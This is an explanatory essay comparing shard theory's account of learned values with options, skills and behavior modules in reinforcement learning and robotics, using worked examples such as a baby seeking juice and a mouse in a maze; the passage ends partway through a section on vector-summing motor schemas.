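# Shards compared with options, skills and behavior modules in reinforcement learning and robotics

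## What shards, options, skills and behavior modules are

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how agents that learn from reward, both people and artificial neural networks, come to have values. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed it in 2022. They propose that a trained agent is steered by many separate learned influences, which they call shards, rather than by one overall goal. Each shard is active in some circumstances and inactive in others.

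Reinforcement learning and robotics already had units similar to shards. An option is a multi-step course of action that an agent can choose as if it were a single move. A skill is a learned behavior that a robot or program can reuse. A behavior module is a component of a robot's controller that links sensing to action for one purpose, such as avoiding obstacles. Researchers can define an option in a few lines of mathematics, and they have built behavior modules into working robots. Turner and Pope described shards mostly in prose and gave no test for identifying one in a network.

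### How reward changes an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score. The program, or agent, acts in steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state s, and takes an action a; its environment returns a number, the reward r, and the next state. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy. Numbers describing the state go in, the network's adjustable weights transform them, and a raw score for each action comes out, the action's logit z. A standard formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

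π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Raising one action's logit makes that action more likely and the others less likely. A flat policy is a single policy that picks every elementary action itself and has no built-in division into parts.

Designers usually want the agent to collect a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later rewards weighted less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward. Many algorithms learn to estimate value because reward often comes late, and a good estimate gives the agent something to learn from before then. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gave the example of a dog trainer who makes a sound before each treat until the sound itself becomes rewarding.

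When reward does arrive, something has to determine which of the network's weights should change, and by how much. This is the problem of credit assignment. One common family of methods, the policy gradient, changes the weights θ after an action by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

where G is the return that followed the action, α is a small step size, and the last term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable. A good outcome therefore makes the action likelier in that state. The return appears only as a multiplier on the change. Nothing in the formula puts an idea of reward into the network, which is the root of the shard theorists' claim that reward works like a chisel on an agent's values and is not itself what the agent values. A network might still learn to represent reward and pursue it, if doing so paid well enough in training; the formula leaves that open.

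A small example shows why such updates could produce behavior that depends on context. Let each logit be a weighted sum of input features x, so that z_a = Σ w_{a,i} x_i. The policy gradient then changes the weight from feature i to the chosen action by α · G · x_i · (1 − π(a|s)). Since x_i is a factor, the weight does not change if the feature was zero when the agent acted. Suppose a baby can grab or not grab, each with probability 0.5, and the only feature is "juice in view", which equals 1. With α and G both set to 1, a single rewarded grab raises the weight for grabbing by 0.5 and lowers the weight for not grabbing by 0.5. The probability of grabbing rises from 50 to about 73 percent when juice is in view and stays at 50 percent when it is not.

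In deep networks, however, many situations share the same internal features, so an update made in one situation also affects others, and what the network learns may not divide neatly by context.

### Juice, shards and bids

Turner and Pope's 2022 post is mainly about people. They assume that most of the fine wiring of the cortex is random at birth, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that simple inborn reward circuits strengthen whatever thinking led to reward. Their running example is a baby and a pouch of juice.

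The baby first tastes juice more or less by luck. The sugar activates the reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as those that moved the hand toward a visible pouch. After some repetitions, the baby has a reflex to grab and drink juice that is in front of it. Meanwhile, predictive learning gives the baby a rough model of the room. One day the baby happens to turn around when the juice is behind it, the reflex fires, and reward follows. Credit assignment then also strengthens turning around in situations where the baby's model places juice behind it. Later the baby begins to plan, using rules such as "if this movement will probably bring a pouch into view, make it". *shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 post that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, summarizes the sequence as grabbing at the pouch, moving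 around to find it, and modelling where it might be.

Turner and Pope define a shard as the contextually activated computations that are "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". The reflex, the turning and the crude planning together form the juice shard because juice rewards strengthened all of them. Each component, such as "if the juice is in front of me, grab it", is a subshard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the post, applies the same idea to friendship. A friend's smile triggers a person's reward circuitry, this reinforces the thoughts that came before it (the decision to meet up, the joke), and over time these form a friendship shard.

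"Context" here means the inputs that reach a circuit inside the brain or network, not the agent's situation. A juice pouch in a cupboard does not activate the baby's juice shard if the baby doesn't know about it, but a false belief that there is juice behind the sofa can. The inputs may also be other thoughts. On AXRP, Pope suggested that a person could have a shard that activates when they notice themselves thinking rudely and pushes them toward kinder thoughts.

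Several shards may be active at once, and a baby who turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither. Turner and Pope therefore suppose that the brain learns a planner that settles on one coherent plan, and they say that shards influence it by "bidding". The active juice shard raises the probability of plans like those that led to juice in the past, and it may lower the probability of others. Turner and Pope mostly deny that shards have purposes of their own, though the word "bidding" suggests it. They write that shards are not full subagents, and they estimate that most are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Turner added, in reply to a reader, that he did not expect even advanced shards to have private models of the world.

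David Udell, who was working with Turner and Pope's group at the time, gave a simpler version in *Shard Theory* (2022). He describes the minimal shard as a circuit that triggers on a particular input and outputs a fixed sequence of behavior good enough to bring more reinforcement. He also proposes a crude rule for credit assignment, which neither he nor anyone else claims to have found in the brain. When reward arrives, the rule strengthens whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds and were not already running before that. Under this rule, a baby who gets a lollipop comes to reach for bright red disks. If crying happened to bring the lollipop near, crying gets credit too, and the two circuits chain together into a larger one. Random twitches within the thirty seconds also get credit, but they gain no further strength because they do not reliably come before sugar.

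Udell disagrees with Turner and Pope about large shards. In his account, mature shards can have rich models of the world and scheme against one another. He explains a student's decision to turn down a place at a prestigious law school as the student's other shards preventing an egotistical shard from growing. "Shard" can therefore mean anything from a reflex to something close to a small person, and how shards compare with engineered modules depends on which kind is meant.

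### Options, skills and behavior modules

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave options their standard form in 1999. An agent that learns and plans one elementary step at a time needs a huge number of steps to connect a distant reward with an early decision. The three researchers therefore wanted an agent to choose "go to the door" the same way it chooses "move one square left", while keeping the existing mathematics of value. An option makes this possible by specifying where a course of action may start, what the agent does while it runs, and when it stops.

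"Skill" is a looser term. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz used it in the mid-1990s for partial policies that an agent extracts from several related tasks and shares among them, so that it does not have to learn each new task from scratch. In robotics, it now usually means a policy trained for one purpose, such as grasping a cup or opening a drawer. Engineers store many of these in a skill library and let a separate selector choose among them. Because training a robot is slow and expensive, skills are meant to be reused across tasks.

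Behavior modules go back mainly to Rodney Brooks at MIT, whose 1986 subsumption architecture stacked them in layers and let higher modules override the signals of lower ones. Most mobile robots at the time sensed their surroundings, built a model of the room, planned with the model and only then moved. This was slow, and a failure at any stage stopped the robot. Brooks connected each module directly to the sensors, so the robot could keep avoiding walls even if the module for exploring produced nothing useful.

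Options, skills and behavior modules are all units that a designer decided on in advance. What a unit does may be learned, as in Thrun and Schwartz's skills, but the designer supplied the rule by which it takes control. Shard theorists make a stronger claim, that rewarding an agent in varied situations produces units even in a flat policy network, which has no parts designed into it. An engineer can point to a behavior module in a wiring diagram, but anyone who claims that a network contains a juice shard has to produce evidence for it and know what would count as evidence.

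### An old idea under a new name?

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher and early critic who sympathized with much of the shard theory program, tried to reduce it to its main claims. He found no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. As far as he could tell, nobody had specified what form a shard's bid takes, how the planner works, how much weight each shard gets, or how the bids add up to an action. He asked for a formalism, even a toy one, and for an attempt to find shards in small trained agents.

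Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, was harsher. He thought shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis, but a restatement of what many machine learning researchers assume by default, that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) had already described intelligence as built from simple parts. For Ngo, the interesting question was how heuristics combine, level by level, into subagents that pursue goals, and he thought shard theory's advocates gave up that question by insisting that shards are not subagents. Another participant in the discussion objected that shard theory begins with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but does little to explain how the first leads to the second.

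A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, where Turner and Pope's post first appeared, thought that most of its claims were true or nearly so, but that almost none of the true ones were new. They were already in the literature on predictive processing and on minds as collections of agents. The reviewer also objected that the new vocabulary made it hard for people who learned about shards to find the older research, and for people who knew that research to contribute. Bids, for example, have a precedent that a reader pointed to in Stephan Guyenet's popular neuroscience book *The Hungry Brain*. In the book's account of how a lamprey chooses what to do, regions of its brain send competing bids to a structure called the striatum, which selects the strongest and holds back the rest. Turner and Pope's post gives no such definite rule for settling conflicts.

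Turner replied that he had always taken "assume it's heuristics" to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about how heuristics chain and interlock to produce intelligence, and the order in which that happens. He wrote that he had felt gaslit by people who told him everyone already knew this but who did not seem to understand it. He also conceded that the account of how shards grow into planners had a substantial gap. He eventually stopped writing theory to look for results, and later cited a network trained to solve mazes as evidence that real systems develop several situational shards.

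His first reply has some force. Shard theory includes a claim about development that the word "heuristics" alone does not. It ties each influence to particular past rewards, so a different reward history should leave different influences behind. But this claim about where shards come from doesn't address Chan's complaints, which were that shard theory doesn't explain how to recognize a shard or what happens when two shards conflict. Originality wouldn't address them either, since an old idea can be exact, as options are. If the reviewer's complaint is right, it is a reason for optimism, because some of the missing definitions may already exist under other names.

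### Five questions to ask of any such unit

A designer who adds a module to an agent has to answer five questions, at least implicitly. Shard theorists have answered some of these more fully than others.

1. **When is the unit active?** For a shard the answer is "when its mental context triggers it". That locates the trigger inside the agent, but leaves open whether a shard is simply on or off or comes on by degrees.

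2. **What does it contribute?** For Udell a small shard puts out a sequence of actions. For Turner and Pope it changes the probabilities of plans. Pope, on AXRP, compared shards to little classifiers that introduce biases into thinking. An action, a score for a plan and a nudge to the next thought are different kinds of output, and a rule that combines one kind may make no sense for another.

3. **How are conflicts settled?** "Bidding" gives the problem a name without solving it. Some conflicts are also spread over time. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, brought up people who do not want an Oreo near them because they know that they would then want to eat it. Pope's explanation was that the sight of an Oreo activates shards whose preferences conflict with those of the person's more abstract shards. Neither influence outbids the other on the spot; one arranges matters so that the other never becomes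 active.

4. **How does the unit arise?** Here shard theory is at its most specific, and the engineers have less to offer, since for the most part they put their units in by hand.

5. **What makes it one unit and not two?** On AXRP, Filan asked whether one and the same shard can be at work both when a person thinks up plans and when they judge them. Pope would not choose between one shard in two roles, two versions of a shard, and two separate kinds. To do so, he answered, would be "confabulating a framework where there isn't evidence to support it". Turner and Pope's definition does not settle it either, because everything depends on the word "similar". Juice and lollipops both reward the baby with sugar, and nothing in the definition determines whether that makes one sweetness shard or two. Udell hints at a different criterion when he notes that shards may share the circuits that detect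 features of the world or keep their own; one could then count shards by their wiring. The two criteria can disagree. Two networks with identical weights but different training histories would have identical wiring, and by Turner and Pope's definition they could still contain different shards.

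## Comparing an option with a shard, part by part

A reader of Turner and Pope's post said that their account of shards, and even some of their vocabulary, closely resembled research on options. Some parts of the two ideas match well and others don't. Options have an exact definition, so we can say which parts differ and by how much.

### The three parts of an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

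- The **initiation set** I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The **internal policy** π gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
- The **termination condition** β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives there.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which there is a door, the internal policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. Another is a robot that docks with its battery charger. If an engineer has written a docking routine that works only when the charger is in sight, the initiation set contains only those states, and the termination condition β equals 1 when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The engineer doesn't have to decide what the routine would do in another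 room.

A second policy, which Sutton and colleagues write μ(s,o), gives the probability of picking option o in state s from the options whose initiation sets include s. The agent then draws an action from the chosen option's π and arrives in a new state s′. There the option stops with probability β(s′); otherwise the agent draws another action from the same π. When the option stops, the agent consults μ again. Researchers call this rule call-and-return, because a program that calls a subroutine likewise regains control only when the subroutine ends. The rule is still standard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triple and leaves a chosen option in control until its termination condition ends it.

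Elementary actions are options too. The agent can start the option "move left" wherever it can move left, the option always selects that one action, and it stops after one step.

Call-and-return requires memory of which option is running. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may require different actions when the arm is in the same position. A neural network that receives only the current state and has no memory can't act differently in the two cases unless the state shows which option the agent started. Any shards in such a network must therefore be activated by the input at every step, rather than taking control and holding it. This is roughly how Turner and Pope describe shards. A brain, or a network with memory, could work either way.

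### Why the mathematics needs one option at a time

The standard theory of reinforcement learning deals with Markov decision processes, the "MDPs" of Sutton and colleagues' title. In these processes, every action takes one step, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. This theory doesn't cover a choice among options, because an option can take three steps or three hundred. An older extension, the semi-Markov decision process, covers such choices by letting actions last for varying lengths of time, as long as the current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of where the agent will end up, how long that will take and how much reward it will collect on the way.

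Sutton and colleagues' first theorem is that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of options that the agent always runs to termination, forms a semi-Markov decision process. The argument is short. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s. How the environment responds to each action depends only on the state at that moment. The option's own choices depend only on what has happened since it started. Nothing from before s makes any difference, so s and o between them fix the probabilities of everything up to the moment the option stops. For planning, two quantities sum this up, where k is the number of steps the option takes:

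r(s,o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k]

p(s′|s,o) = Σ_k γᵏ · Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps)

Here r(s,o) is the reward the agent can expect along the way, and p(s′|s,o) is the chance of stopping in s′, reduced according to how long it takes to get there. The best value the agent can get from state s by choosing among its options is then

V(s) = max_o [ r(s,o) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s,o) V(s′) ]

which has the same form as the equation for one-step actions, so the same planning and learning methods apply.

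The proof depends on the option having sole control. If two units shaped each action together, the result of starting one would depend on what the other was doing, and s and o would no longer be enough to predict it. The theorem therefore does not apply as it stands when several shards are active at once. Shard theorists would have to treat each combination of active shards as a single choice, or work step by step with the combined policy, which would leave the individual shards out of the calculation.

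### Stopping early

An agent that always runs its options to the end misses opportunities to do better. Let Q(s,o) be the agent's expected return from state s if it continues option o until it stops and then chooses by μ. Let V(s) be its expected return if it drops o now and chooses afresh by μ. In their second theorem, Sutton and colleagues proved that if the agent drops an option whenever Q(s,o) is less than V(s), its expected return does not fall from any starting state, and it rises from every state where such an interruption has some chance of happening.

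The proof starts with two agents. One never interrupts, and the other may interrupt its current option once and then never again. They behave identically until the interruption, when the interrupter's expected return is V(s) and the other agent's is Q(s,o), which is smaller. So interrupting once doesn't hurt. The same comparison applies to each later option, and repeating it indefinitely gives the theorem.

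Interrupting a controller before it finishes can save many steps. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a flat area in very small steps. It has seven controllers, each of which heads straight for one landmark and works only within a certain distance of it. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts the corners and needs 474, while an agent that could choose every step freely would need 425. In another example, a sliding mass has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, and one of its two controllers brings it to a stop at position 1. Running that controller to the end takes over 200 steps in total, while interrupting it takes 121.

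The new behavior is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old, but it may not be the best possible. In the landmark example, the agent still takes 49 more steps than necessary. The guarantee also holds only if Q and V are correct for the policy the agent was following, because an agent with bad estimates can drop a good option for a worse one.

In the extreme case, the agent compares its options at every step and always switches to the one with the highest value, so no option needs to run for longer than a step. Sutton and colleagues argue that long options are still useful, because planning with them can find the values much faster than planning one action at a time.

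### Graded interest

A state is either in an option's initiation set or not, whereas the context that activates a shard may well be a matter of degree. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) introduced a graded version of the initiation set, though for a reason unrelated to shards. Methods that learn by adjusting weights in small steps need quantities that vary smoothly, and set membership does not. Option-critic, the best-known method for learning options this way, had left initiation sets out.

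Their interest function I(s,o) gives every option a non-negative number in every state. The agent multiplies its ordinary preference for each option by the interest and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o|s) = I(s,o) μ(s,o) / Σ_o′ I(s,o′) μ(s,o′)

Suppose a baby can go for the juice or for a friendly adult, that μ favors neither, and that the interests are 0.9 for juice and 0.3 for the adult. Multiplying each interest by μ gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the baby picks juice with probability 0.75 and the adult with probability 0.25. If μ favored the adult three to one, each probability would be 0.5. When every interest is 0 or 1, the interests define an ordinary initiation set.

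This is the closest thing in the options literature to a shard's activation, but the rescaling keeps only the relative sizes of the interests. Interests of 0.09 and 0.03 give the same 0.75 and 0.25 as interests of 0.9 and 0.3, although one would expect two barely active shards to have little influence. If only one option is available, the agent always picks it, even when its interest is 0.01. The formula alone therefore does not make interest behave like strength of activation, but a designer can fix this by adding a third option, "carry on as before", with a constant interest of 1. With equal preferences, the chance of going for the juice would then be about 0.41 when the interests are 0.9 and 0.3, and about 0.08 when they are 0.09 and 0.03.

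Interest also matters only when the agent is choosing an option. While an option runs, its interest can fall to nearly zero and the agent will still follow it until β ends it.

Ascari and colleagues use the same formula for a different purpose. They multiply the probability of each option by an estimate of the chance that the agent will complete the option without breaking a safety rule, and then rescale. That chance is the expected product of the chances at each step, so a ten-step option whose steps are each 99 percent safe is about 90 percent safe. They tested this in a simulated city where pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal during school hours. On the larger of two maps, an agent that learned the safety estimates as it went along committed 87 percent fewer violations than the same kind of agent without them.

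Their safety estimate resembles one kind of shard more than any of their options does. It lowers the probability of some choices in some contexts and never performs an action itself, which is close to what Turner and Pope mean by a shard bidding against a plan. But the designers built it as a correction to the chooser, not as one of the agent's options, and wrote the safety rules by hand.

### The parts side by side

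| | Option | Shard | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can act | In the states of its initiation set, or to the degree its interest function gives | When its context activates it, possibly by degrees | Well, especially with interest functions |
| What it contributes | A full internal policy, with a probability for every action wherever it runs | A change in the probability of some plans or actions | Badly, except for the simplest shards |
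| How it ends | Its termination condition stops it, by chance or for certain | Its influence fades when the context goes | Well only if β is high wherever the context is missing |
| Who has control | One option at a time | Several shards can be active at once | Badly |
| Where it comes from | Nothing in the definition: engineers may write it or an agent may learn it | Similar past reinforcement events | No counterpart |
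| What it responds to | States of the world | Inputs to a circuit, including beliefs and other thoughts | Well, if "state" covers what is inside the agent |

The simplest shards in Udell's *Shard Theory* are rote sequences. These are options of an old kind called macro-operators, fixed lists of actions that the agent runs through once started. Sutton and colleagues build macro-operators by chaining one-step options together. Most options are more flexible because their internal policy can respond to each new state. A baby following a rote sequence would keep reaching for a lollipop after someone had taken it away, while one that adjusted its reach as the lollipop moved would have something closer to a typical option.

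Udell also writes about "the contexts in which each of those shards is defined". He says a rule acceptable to several capable shards has to satisfy each of them in its own contexts, and what it recommends elsewhere is undetermined. Similarly, an option's internal policy only has to be specified for the states where the option can run.

The two frameworks differ in what chooses the agent's behavior. Udell describes a drinker whose other shards keep the alcoholic shard in check by avoiding anything to do with alcohol, until something brings alcohol to mind and the alcoholic shard takes over. The takeover resembles call-and-return, but the avoidance is harder to translate. In options terms, the drinker avoids the initiation set of the drinking option. An agent that chooses options by comparing their values has no need to do this, since it could walk into a bar and not start drinking. Avoidance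 makes sense only if the drinker expects to choose differently in the bar, by a standard he doesn't share at home. The options framework has a single chooser and a single stream of reward, so it can represent a drinker who makes a mistake in the bar because he learned badly, but not the conflict Udell describes.

In practice, options and shards differ less in origin than they do in the table. The learning rule that Khetarpal and colleagues describe raises interest in options that end in high-value states. An option becomes more likely to be chosen in a state if using it there led to good outcomes, which sounds a lot like reinforcement strengthening a shard. But this history is part of their method, and the definition of an option doesn't require it. A docking routine written by an engineer who has never rewarded the robot is also an option.

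The mismatch in the last row of the table is the easiest to fix. Mathematically, a "state" can be anything that carries enough information to predict what follows. In one of Khetarpal and colleagues' tasks, an agent looking for a red box in a simulated room receives only a camera image, so its interests depend on what it sees, not on where the box is. Adding the agent's memory and beliefs to the state would allow an option that starts when the baby wrongly thinks there is juice behind the sofa. However, an observer could then no longer tell when an option is available by looking at the room.

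### The baby and the juice as an option

Suppose "go and get the juice" is an option. The baby can start it whenever a pouch is in view, its internal policy covers crawling, reaching and drinking, and the option stops after each step with probability 0.1. It lasts 10 steps on average, with about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still running after 5 steps and about a 12% chance after 20.

Now suppose a friendly adult comes in while the option is running. The option has a 0.1 chance of stopping at each step, however long the baby has already been crawling, so the probability that it hasn't stopped five steps later is 0.59. Suppose also that the baby's interest is 0.9 for the adult and 0.3 for juice, with no other preferences. Each time the option stops, the baby has a 0.75 chance of picking the adult next, so it takes about 13 steps on average for the baby to turn to the adult.

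Shard theory suggests a much quicker change. Seeing the adult activates a friendship shard, which immediately shifts the probabilities of the baby's plans, without anything having to finish first.

A designer who anticipated the adult could close the gap by setting β to 1 in every state with an adult in it. But by the same reasoning, the juice option would also have to terminate for dogs, loud noises and the smell of dinner. Each option would need a list of everything that might matter more than it does, which would defeat much of the purpose of having separate units.

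Interruption gets the same result without the list. Suppose continuing toward the juice is worth 0.5 to the baby and going to the adult is worth 0.8. A fresh choice is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. This is more than 0.5, so the baby drops the juice option as soon as the adult appears. If the fresh choice is juice again, the baby drops it a step later and chooses again, usually settling on the adult within one or two tries. It then keeps going toward the adult, because 0.8 is more than 0.725.

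A baby that chose afresh at every step would often change course. If it headed for the adult with probability 0.75 at each step, it would do so five times in a row only about 24 percent of the time. Turner and Pope brought in a planner to prevent this dithering. Sticking with an option until something better comes along is a simpler solution, and shard theorists could adopt it.

Interrupting options at every step removes most of the difference in timing between options and shards, but the two still do different things. To choose between options, the baby needs a forecast of the return from each, all on one scale. A shard's bid only makes plans more or less likely and doesn't forecast return. Also, however often the baby switches options, each movement comes from just one of them. Two shards could together bend its path so that it reaches the juice by way of the adult's lap, depending on how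 their influences combine. Two options could produce that path only if someone added a third option for it.

### One behavior, many sets of options

The definition of an option is exact but very permissive. Any policy becomes an option if its initiation set contains every state and β is 0 everywhere. That option can start anywhere and never stops on its own. Sutton and colleagues allow such nonterminating options, and mention them when explaining why some learning methods can't handle them. The same policy can also be described as a choice among one-step options that the agent makes again at every time step.

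An agent that walks ten steps down a corridor may be running one ten-step option, two five-step options, or a single action followed by a nine-step option. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide ten steps into consecutive stretches, and the agent's movements are the same under all of them. Being able to describe an agent with options is therefore not evidence that it has any.

Behavior is better evidence of an option when an agent acts differently in the same state depending on what it was doing a moment before, as with the arm that is either picking up or putting down. The agent is then remembering something, plausibly which option it is running. One could put a baby in the same spot with the same view twice, once in the middle of a crawl toward the juice and once just after a nap, and see whether it behaves differently. A difference would be evidence of commitment, although a shard theorist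 could answer that the baby's thoughts were different in the two cases and that thoughts are part of a shard's context. When behavior depends on the current state alone, there isn't even this evidence.

Lawrence Chan made a similar argument about shards in the discussion of his 2022 critique. He thought it was obvious that one can describe an agent as made of policy fragments, but uninformative, because one can divide almost any policy this way. One can even do it to the model of a rational agent that he had offered as an alternative to shard theory. He took the substantive claim to be that different shards care about different things, so that a person has a juice shard and a candy shard. That claim didn't match his experience of his own mind.

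Another participant's introspection led to the opposite conclusion. They described someone reading Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The reader forms a series of associations, such as "given a numbered list of reals, build one that isn't on it", that link together and later come to mind in more abstract settings. This describes learning well, but the participant was thinking more of patterns of thought than of values. The example supports the part of shard theory that Chan had already granted as trivial, but has no bearing on the part he doubted.

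A commenter on Udell's overview argued that shard theory rules some things out, and that you can't say "a shard made me do it" about anything. Whether that is right depends on what a shard must have besides context. Option researchers have faced the same problem with options for decades and have several answers.

### What makes one division better than another

Many option researchers look for **bottlenecks**, places through which many routes pass. The standard example is a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways. An agent has to use a hallway to reach the next room, whatever its final goal, so hallways are good places for an option to end. To find bottlenecks automatically, Bruce Digney looked in the late 1990s for states that an agent visits often or where reward changes sharply. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto looked for states that appear often in successful attempts but not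 in failed ones. Later methods search for states that lie between densely connected regions. Different methods can pick different states, but other people can run each of them.

Options can speed up **planning**. Sutton and colleagues had an agent compute the value of every cell in the four rooms by repeated sweeps, starting with a correct value only at the goal. When the goal was in a hallway and the agent planned one move at a time, correct values spread by one cell per sweep, and most cells still had the value zero after two sweeps. With eight ready-made options, each leading from a room to one of its hallways, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. When the goal was in the middle of a room, these options alone could not solve the task because they end only in hallways. With single moves added, the agent had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. The best set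 of options thus depends on the goal. Adding options can also slow planning when the initial value estimates are too optimistic, according to a 1998 result by Milos Hauskrecht and others that Sutton and colleagues cite.

**Reuse** asks whether options learned for one task help with another. Khetarpal and colleagues had an agent learn two options in a T-shaped maze with two goals, then removed the goal it visited more. The agent with interest functions lost less performance than an option learner without them and returned to its earlier level. A learner with a flat policy did not recover in the time it had. They also trained a simulated cheetah to run forward, then changed the reward so that it had to run backward. The flat learner was best at running forward, but the agent with interest functions ended up ahead after the change. In these experiments, options helped after the task changed,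 but not always before. Khetarpal and colleagues attribute this to specialization. In the four rooms, each learned option's interest function came to have high values in a different part of the grid.

To make their safety estimates well defined, Ascari and colleagues also limit **duration** by assuming that every option ends within some fixed number of steps. In a task without a time limit, this excludes the option that never stops and the juice option above, which has a small chance of running past any fixed number of steps. Both are allowed in a task with a time limit.

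These criteria rank sets of options by how useful they would be, but they don't identify which options an agent already has. Two engineers can divide the same task differently without contradicting each other, though one division may make the robot faster. Shard theorists need more than this, because they claim that certain units exist in a brain or a trained network whether or not anyone finds them useful. If 512 divisions fit equally well, saying that the agent contains one in particular is either arbitrary or false.

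Reuse is the criterion closest to something shard theorists say. If a juice shard is a real unit, it should carry over to a new house as a whole and influence the agent whenever something there activates it. But neither Udell nor Turner and Pope include this in the definition of a shard. Their only criterion beyond context is reinforcement history, which is not part of the definition of an option and can pick out very different units from the engineers' criteria. If an agent in the four rooms is rewarded only for reaching one goal, an option researcher would see a routine for each hallway it uses. By Turner and Pope's definition, those routines together are one shard with several subshards, like the juice shard, because the same reward strengthened them all.

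Sutton and colleagues also taught an agent the eight hallway options with no overall goal. Each option received its own score of 1 for reaching its target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. That makes eight kinds of reward, and so perhaps eight shards, unless reaching one hallway counts as "similar" to reaching another, in which case there is again only one shard. This agent and the previous one could have identical routines and differ only in their reward histories.

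Shard theorists could test whether that record matters by leaving one kind of reward out of training and checking whether the behavior tied to it is missing while the rest stays mostly the same. Turner and Pope do not specify in their definition how cleanly the parts should separate.

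## Rules for combining competing influences

An agent with options runs only one at a time, so it never has to combine them. Several shards can be active together, so the agent has to combine their influences into a single action. Turner and Pope call this bidding but don't give a rule for it. Roboticists and reinforcement learning researchers have written down several rules, which can produce different actions from the same inputs.

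Take a mouse in a maze that can move Left, Up or Right. One module in its controller is for reaching cheese and scores the three moves 6, 4 and 0. Another is for reaching a corner of the maze and scores them 0, 4 and 5. Left is best for the cheese, Right is best for the corner, and Up is a decent move for both. (These numbers are invented. They don't come from the maze-solving network that Turner cited.)

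### Layers and activation

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks made each module a small finite-state machine that changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules run at the same time and send short messages to each other along wires. A higher layer can suppress an input to a lower layer, which replaces the messages arriving on that wire with its own for a set time. It can also inhibit a lower module's output, which blocks its messages for a set time. The designer decides where these connections go, and they stay the same while the robot runs.

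The lowest layer of Brooks's design kept the robot from hitting things. It turned sonar readings into a force pointing away from nearby objects, and a module called "runaway" turned that force into a motor command. The next layer made the robot wander by picking a new heading about every ten seconds. A second module in this layer used the force from the lowest layer to adjust the heading away from obstacles, then sent the result to the motors, suppressing the runaway command. When the wandering layer stopped sending commands, the runaway commands reached the motors again.

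If the mouse's cheese layer sits above its corner layer, the mouse goes Left. The layers send each other only commands, not scores, so the mouse would go Left even if the corner were worth far more. A designer can make the cheese layer depend on context by having it send commands only when the mouse smells cheese. Brooks's robot did blend two considerations when it bent its heading around obstacles, but only because Brooks wrote a module for that blend.

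*How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes a way to let the ranking of modules change with the situation. The modules excite and inhibit one another, and the choice of action emerges from these interactions. Each module has preconditions, expected results and an activation level. For example, a robot with the goal of drinking might have two modules, "drink from cup", which requires a cup in the hand, and "grasp cup", which puts one there. The goal sends activation to the drinking module, which passes some of it back to the grasping module because drinking isn't possible yet. Seeing a cup on the table also sends activation to the grasping module. A module loses activation to others whose preconditions it would undo. Among the modules whose preconditions hold, the robot runs the one with the most activation, if that activation exceeds a threshold. If no module qualifies, the threshold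 falls by a tenth and the process repeats.

In the mouse example, the three moves are modules, and the cheese and corner goals send them activation equal to the scores. If no activation spreads between moves, Left gets 6, Up gets 8 and Right gets 5. Up receives activation from both goals, and their contributions add. The threshold starts at 10 and drops by 10% at a time, to 9, 8.1 and then 7.29. Up's activation now exceeds the threshold, so the mouse goes Up.

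Maes's activation level is a graded version of "contextually activated" in the definition of a shard. *Maes* (1994), a survey page on her architecture, distinguishes her networks from neural networks. The designer of one of her networks states each module's preconditions and results, so it is easy to tell what a module means, whereas a node in a neural network has meaning only in the context of the whole network. A shard in a trained network would have activation but no stated preconditions or results.

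### Arrows and votes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed motor schemas in the late 1980s. Each active schema outputs a vector that points in a direction of travel and whose length is the strength of the influence. A schema for reaching a goal outputs a vector of constant length toward it. A schema for avoiding an obstacle outputs nothing when the obstacle is far away, and a vector pointing away from it that lengthens as the robot gets close. The robot adds the vectors and follows the result.

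In the mouse example, each score can be treated as the length of an arrow in that direction. The cheese module pulls 6 to the left and 4 up, and the corner module pulls 5 to the right and 4 up. Together they pull 1 to the left and 8 up, which is about seven degrees from straight up. The cancellation of left and right helps here, but it can also cause failures. If an obstacle is directly between a robot and its goal, the robot may stop because two equal and opposite arrows add to zero. Arkin used a schema that outputs random arrows to get robots moving again. And if one module steers left around a tree while another steers right, the sum of their arrows points at the tree.

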